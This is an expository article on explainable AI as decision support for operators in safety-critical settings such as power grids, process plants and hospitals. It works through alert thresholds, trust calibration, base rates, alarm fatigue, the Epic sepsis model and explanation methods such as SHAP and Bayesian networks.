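# Explainable AI as decision support for operators in safety-critical work

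## AI alerts and the operator who decides

Explainable AI is research on how to give people usable reasons for a model's output. In safety-critical work, where an error can injure people or cut off a service that a whole region depends on, the person who needs those reasons is the operator. Operators, such as plant operators, air traffic controllers, pilots and ward nurses, are trained, on shift and responsible for a system that is already running. An AI system processes incoming data alongside them and issues an alert, a message that something needs attention, sometimes with a suggested action. The operator then has to accept, check or reject the alert, often within minutes and with other work waiting.

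In process plants, such alerts point to drifting temperatures or vibrations that may come before a pump failure. On ships they warn of a collision course, in hospitals of a patient who may be about to get worse, and in security centres of logins or network traffic that look like an intrusion. Power grids, railways and air traffic control use such tools less than one might expect. For *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked through operating scenarios with European network companies. They describe grid engineers who still search for remedies by hand, from experience, and test them in simulation. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues name GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator,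 a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The Swiss railway's control system offers dispatchers routing options in real time, and the German railway has an automatic dispatching assistant. Air traffic supervisors have no integrated support tool for deciding when to split a busy sector of airspace in two or merge two quiet ones.

### From sensor to action

A power line is a good example because its physical limits restrict how long an operator has to act. As a line carries more current, it heats up and the metal expands. Past a certain point, protection equipment disconnects it automatically, and its load shifts onto neighbouring lines.

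In a hypothetical grid control room at 14:00 on a windy day, sensors report the current on each line and the position of each breaker. The grid company's maintenance staff are responsible for those sensors, and a badly calibrated one will make every later step unreliable. A model combines the readings with forecasts of wind generation and demand and gives one line a score of 0.35, meaning an estimated 35% probability that it will overload by 14:40. The developers who built and tested the model, and the company that accepted it for use, are responsible for the quality of that estimate.

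The score does nothing until software compares it with a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and although it looks like a technical setting it is really a judgement about costs. Call the cost of missing a real overload *M* and the cost of a needless alert *F*. If the probability of an overload is *p*, staying silent costs *pM* on average and sending the alert costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Alerting is the cheaper choice whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed overload is nine times as costly as a needless alert, the threshold comes out at 0.10. The score of 0.35 clears it easily, so a message appears on the operator's screen, naming the line and the expected time. By the model's own estimate this alert is more likely to be false than real, and it was still right to send it. (The sum leaves out the way needless alerts wear down attention as they pile up, which is the problem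 of alarm overload.)

The operator then checks the present flow and simulates the next hour. She may also know something that the model has no data on, such as a field crew about to bring another line back into service. Her options include changing how the grid is connected, moving generation from one power station to another, limiting consumption and drawing on batteries. Each option has what Mussi and colleagues call a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. With a deadline of 14:40, she has until 14:25 to move generation if that takes 15 minutes. A battery that responds in two minutes would let her wait until 14:38 to see whether the wind drops.

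The operator is responsible for whatever she orders. Grid companies' rules name a lead operator in advance, by region or by escalation to management. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that human operators in air traffic management are ultimately responsible for safety, and government guidance from 2025 on AI in industrial control systems also leaves that responsibility with people. This is a little awkward because maintenance staff, developers and whoever set the alert threshold have also shaped the decision, but none of them is in the room when she decides.

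### Four stages, and what happens if nobody answers

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the field its standard way of dividing up such a sequence. It separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. On the imaginary grid, the sensors gather information, the model and threshold analyse it, and the operator chooses an action. The operator and the control equipment at the power stations share the last function, since she gives the order and the equipment executes it.

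With the stages in hand it becomes easier to tell apart several arrangements that can look nearly identical on a screen.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Gathers and analyses data, reports a problem | Chooses a response and carries it out | No response follows |
| Recommendation | Also proposes an action | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, then acts | No response follows |
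| Default action with veto | Selects an action and starts it after a set delay | Can stop it in time | The action goes ahead |
| Automatic action | Selects an action and carries it out at once | Supervises, or reads about it afterwards | The action goes ahead |

The last column matters most. The message "Reduce output at the northern station by 80 megawatts" is a recommendation if nothing happens until the operator acts, but a default action if the reduction starts by itself after a sixty-second countdown. An operator who misses the countdown while on the telephone has then in effect accepted the reduction.

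MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a paper on automation in aviation, describes another arrangement, between a recommendation and a veto, in which the system decides and acts, but only once the human agrees. As with a recommendation, the system does not act if the operator doesn't respond. Unlike with a recommendation, the operator can only agree or refuse, and can't propose an alternative.

In these terms, an AI system provides decision support when it automates the gathering and analysis of information, and perhaps proposes actions, but leaves the choice to a person and takes no action if that person does not respond. The system can still have considerable influence, because its analysis determines what the operator is asked to decide. If the model had scored the line at 0.08, no message would have appeared, and the operator might never have looked at it.

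Regulators draw roughly the same line between AI that supports a decision and AI that makes one, though their labels need careful reading. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses a scale that begins at Level 0, where AI processes information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, the AI helps people acquire information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 is called "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", but it covers systems that take decisions or actions automatically while a human oversees them. At Level 3, there is little or no human intervention in real time, and EASA's proposed guidance allows for operations with no human user present.

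The four stages are good for describing who does what, but it is much less certain that they predict how people will behave. In a debate among human factors researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the field relies too much on constrained, artificial tasks. A control room operator who handles several alerts while briefing a colleague does not move neatly from stage one to stage four.

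### What the operator can read, and what the operator does

An operator can learn the reason for an alert in one of two ways, depending on the model that produced it.

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own calculation explains its output. For example, a hospital ward might use a score that adds up points for breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, with an alert sent to the nurse at seven points. The nurse can see the whole calculation. If four of the seven points came from breathing rate, she can count the patient's breaths again and know immediately whether the alert stands.

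A post hoc explanation uses a second method to account for an opaque model's output after the model has produced it. Suppose the ward replaces its point score with a neural network, which has far too many internal numbers for anyone to follow. When the network flags a patient, a separate program estimates which inputs moved the score most and lists "breathing rate, heart rate" beside the alert. This list may be a poor estimate of what moved the network's score, even though on screen it can look just like the breakdown of the point score.

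*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, what the operator does with the advice. A dispatcher reports trust when she says in a questionnaire that the rerouting tool is excellent, and she relies on the tool when she accepts its proposed route for a late freight train.

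Operators' trust in automation often doesn't match their reliance on it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects whether trust leads to reliance. In a study they cite of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one. Attitude scales can also mislead. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. A survey showing that operators like a new alert system is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its mistakes.

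Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice and overlook evidence against it. On a ship's bridge, for example, an officer might follow the position on the electronic chart even though the depth sounder's readings do not fit it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on an automated navigation system without checking it. When the system malfunctioned, they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

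Experiments suggest that workload, and not just carelessness, contributes a lot to this. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency, the closely related habit of checking too little, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Lee and See likewise report that people whose only job was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many more. Some researchers suspected that inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained the result, but they found the same thing when they repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with rare faults.

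### Why trust should match reliability

Both too little and too much trust in automation can be dangerous, so designers cannot simply aim for as much trust as possible. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit, and pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over while it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. They use the term "calibration" for a good match between trust and what the automation can do. Trust above the system's capability leads to misuse, and trust below it leads to disuse.

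Operators need to be able to tell which recommendations are wrong, and neither trusting the system more nor matching their trust to its average accuracy is enough. If a system gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right, an operator who follows them all makes 80 good decisions. A second operator knows that the system is right 80% of the time and follows 80% of its recommendations, but picks them without any idea which are wrong. On average, she correctly follows 64 (80% of the 80 good ones) and correctly rejects 4 (20% of the 20 bad ones), for a total of 68 good decisions, 12 fewer than the first operator. To get above 80, an operator has to know which recommendations to reject.

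Lee and See use two more terms for what the second operator lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Suppose the grid model is right 95% of the time in calm weather and 65% in storms, with equal numbers of alerts in each. An operator who always expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little in calm weather and too much in storms.

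Trust seems to depend more on knowing where a system fails than on the size of the failure. In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting, so there is no safe figure to design towards. Factors unrelated to reliability also affect trust. For example, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

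Lee and See therefore begin their advice to designers with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They sort the information that can support appropriate trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The grid operator can learn from a record of past performance that the model is usually right, but to judge the alert now on her screen she needs information about process, for instance that today's score depends heavily on a wind forecast that is three hours old. Lee and See recommend showing intermediate results in a form operators can understand, and simplifying the algorithms. They accept that simplifying may make the system less capable, but think that in some circumstances a simpler, weaker system could still be the better one to give an operator. They left how often this is true as a question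 for research.

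## Why operators need the reason behind an alert

An operator who sees only the alert has to judge it by how often the system's past alerts were correct, and for rare faults that rate can be low even when the model is good. In an invented example, a model monitors a compressor in a gas plant and decides in each time window whether to raise an alert. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 contain a real fault. The model detects 95% of those faults and raises a false alert in 2% of the healthy windows.

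Most of a fault detector's alerts can be false even when its error rates look respectable. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 windows of data from a compressor, and 100 of them contain a fault. If it catches 95% of the faults and raises false alerts on 2% of the 99,900 healthy windows, it produces 95 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, and misses five faults. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, is 95 out of 2,093, which is 4.5%, or about 1 in 22.

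The figure is low because the base rate is low, meaning that faults are rare. If the same model monitored an older compressor with 1,000 faults in 100,000 windows, it would produce 950 true alerts and 1,980 false ones, so 32% of its alerts would be real. That share is higher only because the older machine breaks down more often. To judge how seriously to take an alert, an operator therefore needs to know how often her own machine fails, as well as the model's detection and false alarm rates.

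### What one check can do

Suppose the alert now comes with a rationale that identifies the vibration sensor on one bearing. A technician can hold a separate instrument against that bearing and take a second reading. The instrument confirms the vibration 80% of the time when the fault is real, but only 4% of the time when the alert is false.

| | Real faults | False alerts | Share that are real |
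|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Check is positive | 76 | 80 | 49% |
| Check is negative | 19 | 1,918 | 1% |

A positive check is 20 times as likely with a real fault as with a false alert (80% against 4%), so it multiplies the odds of a real fault by 20. Those odds are about 1 to 21 before the check and close to even after a positive result. A negative result divides the original odds by almost five.

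The probability changes only when the operator checks the machine. The rationale helps her choose what to check, since the machine may have dozens of sensors and she has no time to test them all. A reason that sounded convincing but gave her nothing to test would leave the probability at 4.5%, even if she trusted the alert more.

The second reading also has to be independent of the first. If the bearing sensor has drifted and reads too high, an operator who checks it by calling up the same sensor on another screen will see the same wrong number. This check confirms false alerts as well as real ones, so she can't use it to tell them apart.

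If a second instrument is very informative, developers should often feed its readings to the model. If that cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%, the share of real alerts would rise to 49% without anyone leaving the control room. The case for giving the operator a reason is therefore strongest where she has or can get information that the model can't. For instance, she might send someone to listen to the machine, or know that a maintenance crew has just been working on it.

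### When it pays to act

Whether 49% or 1% is high enough to act on depends on what the mistakes cost. The operator can use the rule that set the threshold for sending an alert in the power grid example, but she applies it to her own decision, after she has seen the evidence. If *p* is the probability of a fault, *C*_false the cost of a needless action and *C*_miss the cost of leaving a real fault alone, she should act when

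*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If a needless shutdown of the compressor costs one unit and an untreated fault costs 50, shutting down has the lower expected cost once the probability of a fault exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

At 4.5%, a bare alert is already above that threshold. An operator with no further information should act on all 2,093 alerts, although more than nineteen in twenty are false, and the needless actions will cost her 1,998 units. With the check she can do better. A positive result (49%) is well above 2% and a negative one (1%) is below it, so she acts only on the positives. She pays 80 units for needless actions and 950 for the 19 real faults where the check came out negative, about 1,030 in all. (The five faults that the model never detected cost the same either way.)

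The check roughly halves the cost but leaves 19 detected faults untreated. Those 19 cases account for more than 90% of the remaining cost. In each one, the system gave a correct warning, and the operator dismissed it because they were following the best available rule.

The advantage depends on the price of a mistake:

| Cost of a miss, in needless actions | Threshold for acting | Ignore every alert | Act on every alert | Act after a positive check |
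|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 950 | 1,998 | 270 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 4,750 | 1,998 | 1,030 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 19,000 | 1,998 | 3,880 |

In the last row, the check makes things worse if the operator follows its result. When a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless action, even a 1% chance of a fault justifies a shutdown, so she should act whatever the instrument shows. For this compressor, the check can improve the decision only if a miss is between about 1 and 101 times as bad as a needless action. Outside that range, the operator should do the same thing whatever the result, and the rationale will have to be useful in some other way.

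The example also assumes that checking is free. With 2,093 checks to make, the saving disappears once each check costs more than about 0.46 times as much as a needless action, so sending a technician across the site for every alert could easily be worse than switching to a spare machine. The example treats every fault as equally costly and gives the operator one chance to catch it, whereas a real bearing fault would probably trigger further alerts as it got worse. It also assumes that somebody knows the 80% and 4% figures, which a plant could learn only by recording the results of its checks for a long time.

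### How false alarms wear down the response

The example also assumes that the operator treats the two-thousandth alert as carefully as the first. But after many false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry-wolf effect". In hospitals, where monitors and pumps sound all day, the usual term is alarm fatigue.

An alert system's silence also carries information. An operator can ignore an alert, or she can stop trusting the silence and go back to watching the raw data. Human factors researchers call responding to an alert "compliance" and leaving the data alone during silence "reliance", which is narrower than the word's usual meaning. In principle, the two should not affect each other. On the compressor, 95% of alerts are false but only 5 of the 97,907 silent windows contain a fault, so a perfectly rational operator would doubt the alerts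 and still trust the silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. In the experiment, 32 students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, one had an alarm that was always right, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect.

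The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid at all. On the standard measure of this ability (higher is better), they scored 2.04 and the unaided group scored 3.03. The group whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61, which was not reliably different from the unaided group's score. In the seconds before any alarm sounded, the students with the false-alarm-prone aid also steered less accurately in the joystick task than the group with the perfect alarm. The false alarms had apparently led them to stop trusting that silence meant a normal reading, so they were checking the gauge themselves.

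They rarely ignored real alarms, responding to 93% of them, against 96% in the group with the perfect alarm. They lost accuracy mainly by also going along with 35% of the false ones, presumably because reading the gauge took effort while they were steering. If that's right, a rationale that requires a laborious check from the operator could fail in the same way.

The study was small, with about eight students in each group. Failures occurred in half the trials, so even the bad alarm was right 56% of the time. An operator whose alerts are right 4.5% of the time has far more reason to ignore them. The experiment is fairly good evidence that false alarms can make an aid worse than having no aid, but it can't show how far compliance would fall in a plant where real faults are rare.

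### Milford Haven and the defined response

Even accurate alarms can overwhelm operators. When one part of a process plant goes wrong, pressures, levels and flows elsewhere soon leave their normal ranges too, and each sets off its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

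During an alarm flood, an operator receives dozens of accurate messages with no indication of which one reports the cause and which report its consequences. She needs an explanation that connects them, which a probability on each message would not provide.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws several lessons from the accident, including the need to document how operators must respond to each alarm and to have no more alarms than the person at the control board can effectively monitor. It also recommends that certain high-level alarms promptly trigger the removal of liquid from the drum that protects the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off waste gas.

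The number of alarms a person can monitor is partly a matter of convention. The best-known figures come from EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, whose guide *Alarm Systems* is now in its fourth edition (2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports the guide's benchmarks. Operators should get on average no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The same article quotes an account of an Esso site where operators were expected to handle three or four hundred alarms a day, and where investigators once counted 8,500 in a twelve-hour shift.

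AI alerts can use up this allowance quickly. If each of the compressor's monitoring windows lasts ten minutes, its 2,093 alerts are spread over nearly two years, or about three a day. A plant using the same model on a hundred similar machines would get an alert roughly every five minutes, twice the benchmark rate, not counting its ordinary alarms.

The process industries' main answer is to be strict about what counts as an alarm. The American standard ISA-18.2, as cited in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, defines an alarm as a signal of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". HSE likewise wants every alarm to be useful and relevant to the operator and to "have a defined response", with enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. A message that requires no action from the operator may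 belong in a log, but it should not interrupt her.

Plants apply the rule through a review called rationalisation. As a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA) describes it, engineers compare each existing or proposed alarm with the plant's written criteria. For each alarm that passes, they record the setpoint (the value at which the alarm sounds), the cause, the consequence and the operator's action. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), also covers justifying individual alarms and removing those that fail the review.

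A conventional alarm has its rationale written in advance. For example, if the level in a tank passes 90%, the likely cause is a blocked outlet, and the operator opens the bypass. This is harder to do for an AI alert because the same score can have many causes. A compressor score of 0.35 might come from a worn bearing, a clogged filter or a faulty sensor, each of which requires a different action. Reviewers could list "investigate" as the operator's action, since HSE's principles do allow for alarms that require assessment instead of action. But "investigate" gives the operator little guidance. If the alert names the component, the plant can define separate responses for bearing and filter alerts, and the operator knows which one to use.

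An operator's response to an alarm is sometimes formally part of a plant's protection against a major accident. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that a company credits with reducing the risk of such an accident. The safety function then consists of the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve or switch the operator uses. The guidance distinguishes alarms credited with reducing the risk by a factor of up to ten from those credited with a larger reduction, and calls for additional documentation, training and testing for both.

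An operator who acts on every compressor alert deals with 95 of the 100 faults, which reduces the number of untreated faults by a factor of 20. If she acts only after a positive check, she deals with 76, and the factor drops to about four. The second policy is cheaper on the assumed costs, but a company that had claimed a tenfold reduction in its safety case could not use it. The company would need a better check, or it would have to act on every alert and accept the needless shutdowns.

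### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals have met the base-rate problem on a large scale. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model to give early warning of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100, and the score could trigger an alert to staff.

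Outside researchers then tested the model on their own patients, most famously in a validation published in 2021, and several teams found that it did much worse than Epic's figures suggested. These studies usually measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three external studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in different settings ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

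One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises because of the order partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. A nurse who could see that the alert was based on the antibiotic order would have known at once that it gave the team little new information, which she could not tell from the score alone.

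Those results are for an older version of the product that is still in use. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and ran the first version silently on the same patients for comparison. The new model did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

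| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC of version 2 | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts to evaluate per case within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 43 |

The model's AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but a larger share of flagged patients had sepsis in Oregon because the base rate of sepsis was more than three times as high there.

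The last column is closer to what a nurse experiences. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a given alert correctly predicts sepsis within the next four hours only 2% to 4% of the time, about the same as for the invented compressor. The same alerts can be 26% right or 2% right, depending on whether one counts patients over a whole stay or single predictions over four hours. An alert that states a probability should therefore also state the period it covers.

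A bare score also means different things at different hospitals. The cutoff that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a nurse who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what counts as high. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model on their own patients, plan how staff will handle false positives, and silence repeat alerts. They examined, for instance, silencing alerts for eight hours after the first.

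Silencing alerts reduces interruptions, but it doesn't help the nurse decide what to do about the alerts that still reach her. She also needs to know what raised the score. She can probably leave an alert if the cause was a blood result that the team acted on an hour ago, but she should go and look at the patient if it was a breathing rate that nobody has explained.

That reason has become harder to find as the model has improved. The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, essentially a weighted sum of the patient's data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second as an ensemble of decision trees that uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and more. Nobody can read such an ensemble as they would a weighted sum, so the reason for an alert has to come from a post hoc explanation.

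### Diagnosis, handover and accountability

A reason can be useful even when it doesn't affect whether the operator acts. IEC's model divides the operator's work into detecting, diagnosing and responding, and an alert handles the detecting. If missing a fault would be so serious that the compressor operator must act on every alert, she still has to choose between slowing the machine, changing the oil filter and switching to the spare. A reason that points to the bearing rather than the filter helps her choose. But an operator who has read "bearing" may be slower to think of the filter, so a wrong reason could do more harm at this step than no reason.

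The next shift also needs to know the reason behind an alert. Suppose the compressor alert sounds at 05:40, the check finds no fault, and the day shift takes over at 06:00. If the log contains only "compressor alert, no action", the incoming operator can't tell whether her colleague tested the bearing or ignored the alarm after growing tired of it. If the log records the bearing, the hand-held reading and the time, she can repeat the measurement at the next alert and see whether the reading has risen.

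The same record matters if the machine later fails. The operator is responsible for the decision, and she will eventually be wrong about 19 of the compressor's real faults despite following a sensible rule. An investigator who sees only that the system raised an alert and she dismissed it will tend to blame her. If the record also includes the reason for the alert and the result of the check, the investigator can see that the chance of a fault was about 1% when she decided, and can ask whether the plant chose the right threshold. The system has to store the reason as she saw it, because an updated model might give a different one for the same data.

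Engineers can also learn from these records. If forty false alerts in a month all list the same vibration sensor as the reason, the sensor probably needs recalibrating, and that one repair could prevent all such alerts.

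## How the reason is computed, and whether it is the real one

An operator can act on a reason, log it and pass it to the next shift without learning whether it matches what the model computed. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does match. Faithfulness depends mostly on how the software produces the explanation.

A cut-down version of the compressor model makes the common methods easier to compare. It uses two readings, temperature and vibration, and this morning both are high. With neither reading known, the model puts the probability of a fault at 0.05. It gives 0.20 with temperature alone, 0.35 with vibration alone and 0.80 with both. (For simplicity, an unknown reading counts as one at its usual level.) Depending on the type of model and the explanation software, the operator could read any of these reasons for the alert:

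| Method | What the operator might read |
|---|---|
| Additive model | Vibration multiplies the odds of a fault by 10, temperature by 5 |
| Decision tree | Vibration is above 7 mm/s and temperature is above 90 °C |
| Bayesian network | Worn bearing 54%, clogged filter 23%, faulty sensor 23% |
| Feature attribution | Vibration +0.45, temperature +0.30 |
| Counterfactual | No alert if vibration were at its usual level |
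| Similar past cases | Five closest matches: four worn bearings, one faulty sensor |
| Heatmap | A thermal image with the bearing housing coloured red |
| Language model | "High vibration and rising temperature suggest bearing wear" |

Additive models, decision trees and Bayesian networks are interpretable. The other reasons in the table are usually post hoc.

### Models that people can read directly

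An additive model gives each reading its own curve, looks up today's value on each curve and adds the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(temperature) + *f*₂(vibration) + …

The operator sees the size of each term, and the list is exact because the terms make up the whole calculation. A points-based score like the ward nurse's rounds the terms, replacing curves with steps, so that she can add it up by hand. Because of this rounding, one extra breath a minute can move a patient into the next band and set off an alert, even though the patient's condition has hardly changed.

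In a plain additive model, the effect of one reading can't depend on another. Most additive models that estimate probabilities add effects on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to multiplying odds. On the compressor, the high temperature raises the odds of a fault from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75, and the high vibration raises them by a factor of about 10. Together they give odds of 2.6:1, or a probability of 0.72. The figure should be 0.80, because heat and vibration together raise the odds more than their separate effects suggest. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when complicated interactions dominate the data, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones.

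The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular additive model, can close this gap by adding a term for selected pairs of readings, which people can view as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps these methods learn are often too irregular for practitioners to check against their knowledge of the machine. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with pair terms.

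A decision tree sorts the readings through yes-or-no questions, which the training program chooses to separate past faults from healthy windows. The operator sees the path through the tree as a rule, such as "alert if vibration is above 7 and temperature is above 90". Trees handle combinations such as heat plus vibration easily. They handle gradual change less well, since a rise in vibration from 6.9 to 7.1 may be enough to trigger an alert. Retraining on slightly different data can also produce a very different tree, which operators must then learn to read. Developers usually gain accuracy by combining hundreds of trees, as in the second version of Epic's sepsis model, but the result then depends on hundreds of paths, so no single path is the reason for it.

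### Tracing an alarm to a probable cause

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, with a table of probabilities for each item in it. The operator or the sensors supply observations, and the software uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each cause has become. In the simplest case every compressor alert has exactly one of three causes:

| Cause | Share of past alerts | Chance that both readings are high | Probability given both readings | Probability after a normal hand-held reading |
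|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 10% | 70% | 54% | 20% |
| Clogged filter | 30% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| Faulty sensor | 60% | 5% | 23% | 40% |

For each cause, the software multiplies its share of past alerts by the chance that it would produce today's readings, then scales the results to add up to 100%. A worn bearing goes from the least likely cause to the most likely. If a technician then holds an instrument against the bearing and finds nothing, the operator can enter that result. The last column shows the updated percentages, assuming that the instrument misses a worn bearing 20% of the time and reads normal 96% of the time when the bearing is not worn. Few other methods let operators add their own evidence so easily.

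Real networks are larger. *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (2025) describes ALARM, a well-known network from 1989 that links 16 patient measurements to 8 possible diagnoses through 13 intermediate variables. A similar diagram could connect the alarms in a flood like the one at Milford Haven. *LMT* (2026) presents a method for learning such a diagram from written alarm records, based on which alarms tend to come before others. In its simulated process, trouble can start in the feed, spread through the reactor and the distillation column, and end in the recovery unit, so an operator who gets alarms from all four would look at the feed first.

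The order of events can suggest a cause but doesn't prove it. A leak could set off a fast pressure sensor and then a slow temperature sensor, and a method that relies on timing might wrongly identify the pressure change as the cause of the temperature change. A network also can't identify a cause that nobody included in it. If a cracked pipe is missing from the diagram, its probability goes to the bearing, the filter and the sensor, and the screen still shows a total of 100%. Size is also a problem, because an item with ten possible on-or-off causes needs a table of 1,024 rows.

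### Dividing up the score

For models that nobody can read, the usual fallback is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. SHAP, the best-known tool, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let *n* be the number of inputs and *v*(*S*) the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The share of input *i* is

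*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In words, add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output rises when *i* joins, and average this over every possible order.

The compressor has only two orders:

| Order | Rise from temperature | Rise from vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
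| Vibration first | 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The two shares add up to 0.75, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.80. Shares computed this way always add up to the full change, which makes them easy to show in a bar chart. But the separate effects of the readings, 0.30 and 0.15, account for only 0.45 of the rise. The other 0.30 appears only when both readings are high, and the formula splits it equally between them. An operator who sees only "+0.45" and "+0.30" can't tell how much the combination mattered.

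Thirty sensors form more than a billion sets, so the software usually has to estimate the shares from a sample. LIME, another common tool, makes many small changes to today's readings, records the scores and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Its answer depends on how large those changes are. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the field, cites research that found both LIME and SHAP explanations brittle, and notes that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output.

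### Baselines, twin sensors and causes

A Shapley share depends on what the software puts in place of an unknown reading. Today's temperature looks high if the replacement values come from a whole year of data, including idle nights, but it may be normal compared with only the hours at full load. In that case, the starting point rises from 0.05 to 0.20, temperature's share falls from 0.30 to zero, and vibration's rises to 0.60, even though the model and the readings are the same. The first result explains why this hour differs from an average hour, and the second explains why it differs from other busy hours, so the display should state which comparison it uses.

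Correlated sensors cause a different problem. Suppose the plant fits a second vibration sensor to the same bearing, and the two always agree. Some versions of the method estimate a missing reading from the known ones, so either vibration sensor is now as informative as both. Averaged over the six orders, temperature gets 0.35 and each vibration sensor gets 0.20. Vibration used to be the main reason, but a display that shows only the top item will now show temperature. The new sensor would get its 0.20 even if the model ignored it, because the old sensor's reading can be estimated from it.

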